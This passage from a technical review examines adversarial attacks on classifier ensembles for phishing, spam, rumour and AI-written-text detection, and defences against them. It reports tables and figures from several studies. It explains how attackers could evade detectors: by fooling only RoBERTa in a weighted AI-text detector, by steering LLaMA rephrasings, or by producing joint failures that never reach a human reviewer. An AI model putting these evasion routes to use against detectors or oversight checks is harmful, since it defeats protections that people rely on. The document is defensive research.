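These results predate current language models and include no tree models, character edits or paraphrases. More recent evidence comes from network traffic rather than text. Alatawi (2026), in *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, made edits against one neural network and tried them on other intrusion detectors. The average success rate was 41% before any defence. So transfer remains a practical threat, but neither study measured how often edits transfer between word-count trees and a transformer.

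### Why trees can look robust when they are not

Many attacks depend on finding the small change that would lower the score fastest. An attacker with access to a neural network's internals can calculate this from the gradient, the slope of the score with respect to each input. Without that access, the attacker can estimate the slope by changing one input slightly and seeing how the output changes.

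An attack that estimates the slope of a classifier's output fails on trees, because their output is flat between cut points and the estimate is usually zero. The attack then has no direction to follow, even if a slightly larger change would cross a cut point and reverse the classification.

Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, measured how misleading this can be. They trained XGBoost and a random forest on four sets of security data, one of which describes phishing websites by 48 features of their addresses and pages. Their robustness index is the model's accuracy averaged over a range of edit sizes, from no change up to 0.3 standard deviations per feature. The results for phishing websites were:

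| Attack | XGBoost | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary accuracy) | 0.981 | 0.977 |
| ZOO, which estimates gradients | 0.980 | 0.915 |
| HopSkipJump, which uses only verdicts | 0.653 | 0.805 |
| Square Attack, a random search that uses scores | 0.362 | 0.793 |

XGBoost would have seemed almost immune if it had been tested only with ZOO. Giving ZOO ten times as many steps didn't make the attack more effective. The gap between ZOO and Square Attack was similar on the other three datasets, averaging more than 0.5 over five repetitions on each. The random forest's score fell more under ZOO than XGBoost's did, probably because averaging many trees makes the output change in smaller increments.

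The 0.36 is not an estimate for trees that classify text. The attacks changed each feature value separately, but a writer can change word counts only by whole numbers, and one new word may alter several features at once. Some of the edited feature lists may not describe any possible website or message.

The finding still matters for testing mixed ensembles. If an attack on the combined score relies on estimated gradients, it gets useful directions only from the neural members, so the trees appear to add protection. A random search doesn't need gradients, so a claim that trees protect an ensemble needs to hold under both kinds of attack.

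### Cleaning up the characters

Some joint misses happen because one edit damages every member's input. The direct remedy is to normalise the text before classifying it, by removing invisible characters, replacing look-alike characters with ordinary letters, and correcting spelling.

In *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025), Kulal, Arannonu and colleagues added spelling correction and word splitting to a phishing filter, for example to change "apayment" to "a payment" and "travelagenc" to "travel agency". They tested five learners with each of three kinds of features, using emails that were from later years than the training data and had no adversarial edits.

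F1 rose in nine of the 15 combinations and fell in six, so the conclusion that the extra cleaning consistently helped is too strong. All five models that used TF-IDF word counts improved, the random forest most, from 77.4% to 82.7%. This makes sense because word-count models lose a misspelled word entirely. But the best model overall, a neural network on averaged word representations, fell from 86.6% to 84.4%. Spelling correction can introduce wrong words, and it removes misspellings that were a sign of phishing.

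Normalisation can't undo a change that leaves ordinary, correctly spelled words. Chai and colleagues point out that it does little against common synonyms and rewritten sentences, and that attackers can avoid the patterns it corrects. It also makes every member depend on the same corrector. If an attacker changes "free" to "fere" and the corrector turns that into "fare", every member receives the wrong word. Also giving one member the uncorrected text would preserve the evidence of tampering.

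### Training members on edited text

Adversarial training addresses a different cause of failure, which is that a member has never been trained on a particular kind of edit. It can be very effective against known edits, as BERT's results on look-alike characters in text messages showed. The gains may be smaller against a wider range of attacks. In Chai and colleagues' tests on rumours, standard adversarial training reduced the success rate of character edits against BERT from 56.9% to 50.6%, and that of a mixed attack on the most influential words from 75.0% to 63.4%.

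Trees have no gradients to guide the creation of training examples, so Rajhans and Khawarev used Square Attack instead. They added edited copies equal to a quarter of the training data. XGBoost's robustness on phishing websites rose from 0.37 to 0.76, with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy, but on one of the network-traffic datasets it rose by only 0.075. The same training can help one ensemble member and harm another, since the random forest became slightly less robust on phishing websites.

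In Alatawi's tests, an adversarially trained ensemble reduced the average attack success rate from 41% to 3%. But the edits all came from attacks on one neural network, so the tests measured only how well those edits transferred, and they don't show how the ensemble would fare against an attacker who searched for edits against it.

Training every member on the same edited examples could also leave them with the same weaknesses. The overlap between their errors needs measuring again after training, on kinds of edit that the training left out.

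### Choosing members by the errors they share

If members fail together because they are too similar, choosing the most accurate ones may be a mistake. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, prove that accuracy is the right criterion for choosing members when their errors are independent, and show how it can fail when they aren't. In one medical example, most models in a GPT-only group with an average accuracy of 81% gave the same wrong answer. Four models from different companies, with an average accuracy of 72%, voted three to one for the correct answer.

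Their method starts with one model and repeatedly adds the model whose answers give the most information about the correct label beyond what the models already chosen provide. On two sets of questions and a set of film reviews, it did better than choosing models by accuracy. These tests used language models on unedited text, but the same procedure would work with classifiers' predictions on edited text.

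Even a good selection leaves a minimum error rate if all the candidates share some difficulty. Turkmen and colleagues calculate this minimum with the same kind of hidden-score model that Chen used to predict joint failures. If every model has error rate e and every pair of hidden scores has correlation ρ, then even an unlimited number of models can't get below

Φ(Φ⁻¹(e)/√ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve. With e = 10% and ρ = 0.5, the limit is about 3.5%. With independent errors it would be zero. The formula assumes that errors are equally common in both classes, which is unlikely under attack, since attackers mainly cause misses.

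A defender who expects an adaptive attacker should compare candidate pairs of classifiers by their joint miss rate on the kind of edit they handle worst, instead of their average across edits. A pair that jointly misses 7% of misspelled messages and 7% of paraphrased ones is safer than a pair that jointly misses 1% and 11%, although the second pair has the lower average.

### ARHOCD: rephrasing, five transformers and learned weights

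ARHOCD, a detector built by Chai and colleagues, combines several remedies. The language model LLaMA writes several rephrasings of each text. Five transformers (BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa, XLNet and ALBERT) score the original and every rephrasing, and the detector compares a weighted average of all the scores with a threshold.

The rephrasings are meant to dilute the edit. If an edited rumour scores 0.1 but four rephrasings score 0.7 each, the plain average is 0.58, which is above a flagging threshold of 0.5. Chai and colleagues prove a lower limit on the chance of a correct verdict, and this limit rises with the number of rephrasings. The proof assumes the scores vary independently. If they are correlated, extra rephrasings eventually stop helping, just as extra voters do.

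A small neural network sets the weights. It starts from the rule that a rephrasing counts for less if the transformers disagree about it, and a transformer counts for less if its scores vary between rephrasings. Training alternates between the transformers and the weighting network, using edited texts for both.

An experiment on rumours, run without the learned weights, measured the effect of rephrasing separately from the effect of adding models. The most successful of four attacks fooled plain BERT 75.0% of the time, BERT with rephrasings 31.9%, and all five transformers with rephrasings 19.7%. Rephrasing reduced the attack's success more than adding models did, and it works by changing the text, much as normalisation does.

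Chai and colleagues then removed or replaced parts of the complete detector. The table gives the share of edited rumours that fooled each version. The "new attack" is one the detector hadn't been trained on.

| Version | Attacks used in training | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| Complete detector | 10.6% | 13.2% |
| Only BERT | 14.9% | 30.7% |
| Only XLNet, the best single transformer | 13.6% | 23.1% |
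| Fixed weights | 11.8% | 14.8% |
| No adversarial training | 13.6% | 16.8% |
| Adversarial training of the transformers only | 11.3% | 13.9% |

Using five transformers instead of the best one cut the share of edits that succeeded by about ten percentage points under the new attack, but by only three under the familiar ones. Learned weights improved on fixed weights by less than two points in both cases. The ensemble therefore helped most against the attack its members had not been trained to resist. All five members are transformers, so the results don't show whether adding tree-based models would have helped.

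Chai and colleagues assume an attacker who knows how the detector works, but their experiment appears to have tested all the detectors on the same edited texts, so nobody searched for edits that would fool the complete ARHOCD. An attacker who did might look for wording that LLaMA rephrases into something harmless, which would lower all five transformers' scores together.

### A hybrid ensemble with optimised weights

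*Simplex-Optimized Hybrid Ensemble for Large Language Model Text Detection* combines more varied members to detect AI-written text: a fine-tuned RoBERTa, a probability score modelled on DetectGPT's, and a random forest on five style features. The verdict depends on a weighted average of their outputs, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. The researchers tried all combinations of weights in steps of 0.05 on separate validation texts. The best weights were typically close to 0.55 for RoBERTa, 0.30 for the probability score and 0.15 for the forest.

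| Version | Accuracy | False alarms on scientific articles |
|---|---|---|
| All three, optimised weights | 94.2% | 5.8% |
| Without RoBERTa | 89.7% | 7.9% |
| Without the probability score | 91.1% | 6.4% |
| Without the style-feature forest | 92.0% | 8.6% |

RoBERTa alone reached 89.2%, and an average with equal weights reached 92.5%. About two thirds of the gain over RoBERTa therefore came from combining the members, and the rest came from weighting them unequally. The forest was the weakest member, but removing it increased false alarms more than removing any other member did.

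On AI-written texts that another program had paraphrased, the ensemble's accuracy was 87.3%, compared with 73.1% for RoBERTa and 75.5% for the probability score. The reported gain of 14.2 points is over RoBERTa, but the gain over the probability score, the better of those two members, is 11.8 points. Small differences between versions deserve caution because the results for each source, given the test set's composition, imply that the ensemble detected 90.6% of AI-written texts, while the overall figure is 93.1%.

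The paraphrases were fixed in advance, but the weights suggest what an adaptive attacker would do. The probability score and the forest have a combined weight of 0.45, so even if both give a text the maximum AI-written score, it falls below the 0.5 threshold and passes once an edit pushes RoBERTa's score below about 0.09. The weights that work best on ordinary text can therefore let an attacker succeed by fooling only one model.

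### Sending disagreements to a person

Another remedy is to have a person review the messages on which the two members disagree. The filter blocks a message if both members flag it and delivers it if neither does. In the earlier example of 1,000 edited spam messages, it would block 760, send 180 to the reviewer and deliver 60. A perfect reviewer would catch only as much spam as the any-flag rule does, but would deliver legitimate messages that only one member had flagged.

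Reviewing the messages on which the two members disagree takes work. Suppose 10,000 messages include 500 edited spam messages, which the members miss at the same rates as before, and each member wrongly flags 2% of legitimate messages, independently of the other. The reviewer then receives about 462 messages, of which 90 are spam. Another 30 spam messages reach their recipients without review because both members passed them.

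Those 30 are the joint failures, and no rule based on disagreement can find them. An adaptive attacker who defeats every member produces this kind of message, so the most successful attacks are the least likely to reach a person. ARHOCD's starting rule for weights has a similar weakness, because it gives more weight to rephrasings on which the transformers agree, even when they agree on the wrong label.

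Reviewers may also rely on explanations of which features led to a verdict. Rajhans and Khawarev found that the gradient-estimating attack hardly changed XGBoost's verdicts but considerably changed the explanations for them. A reviewer could therefore receive a message that deserves review with a misleading explanation of why it is suspicious.

To find joint failures, someone has to check messages that every member passed. In the example, a random check of 300 of those roughly 9,154 messages would have about a 63% chance of including at least one of the 30 missed spam messages. Recipients' complaints can reveal more, and they don't depend on any member having flagged the message.
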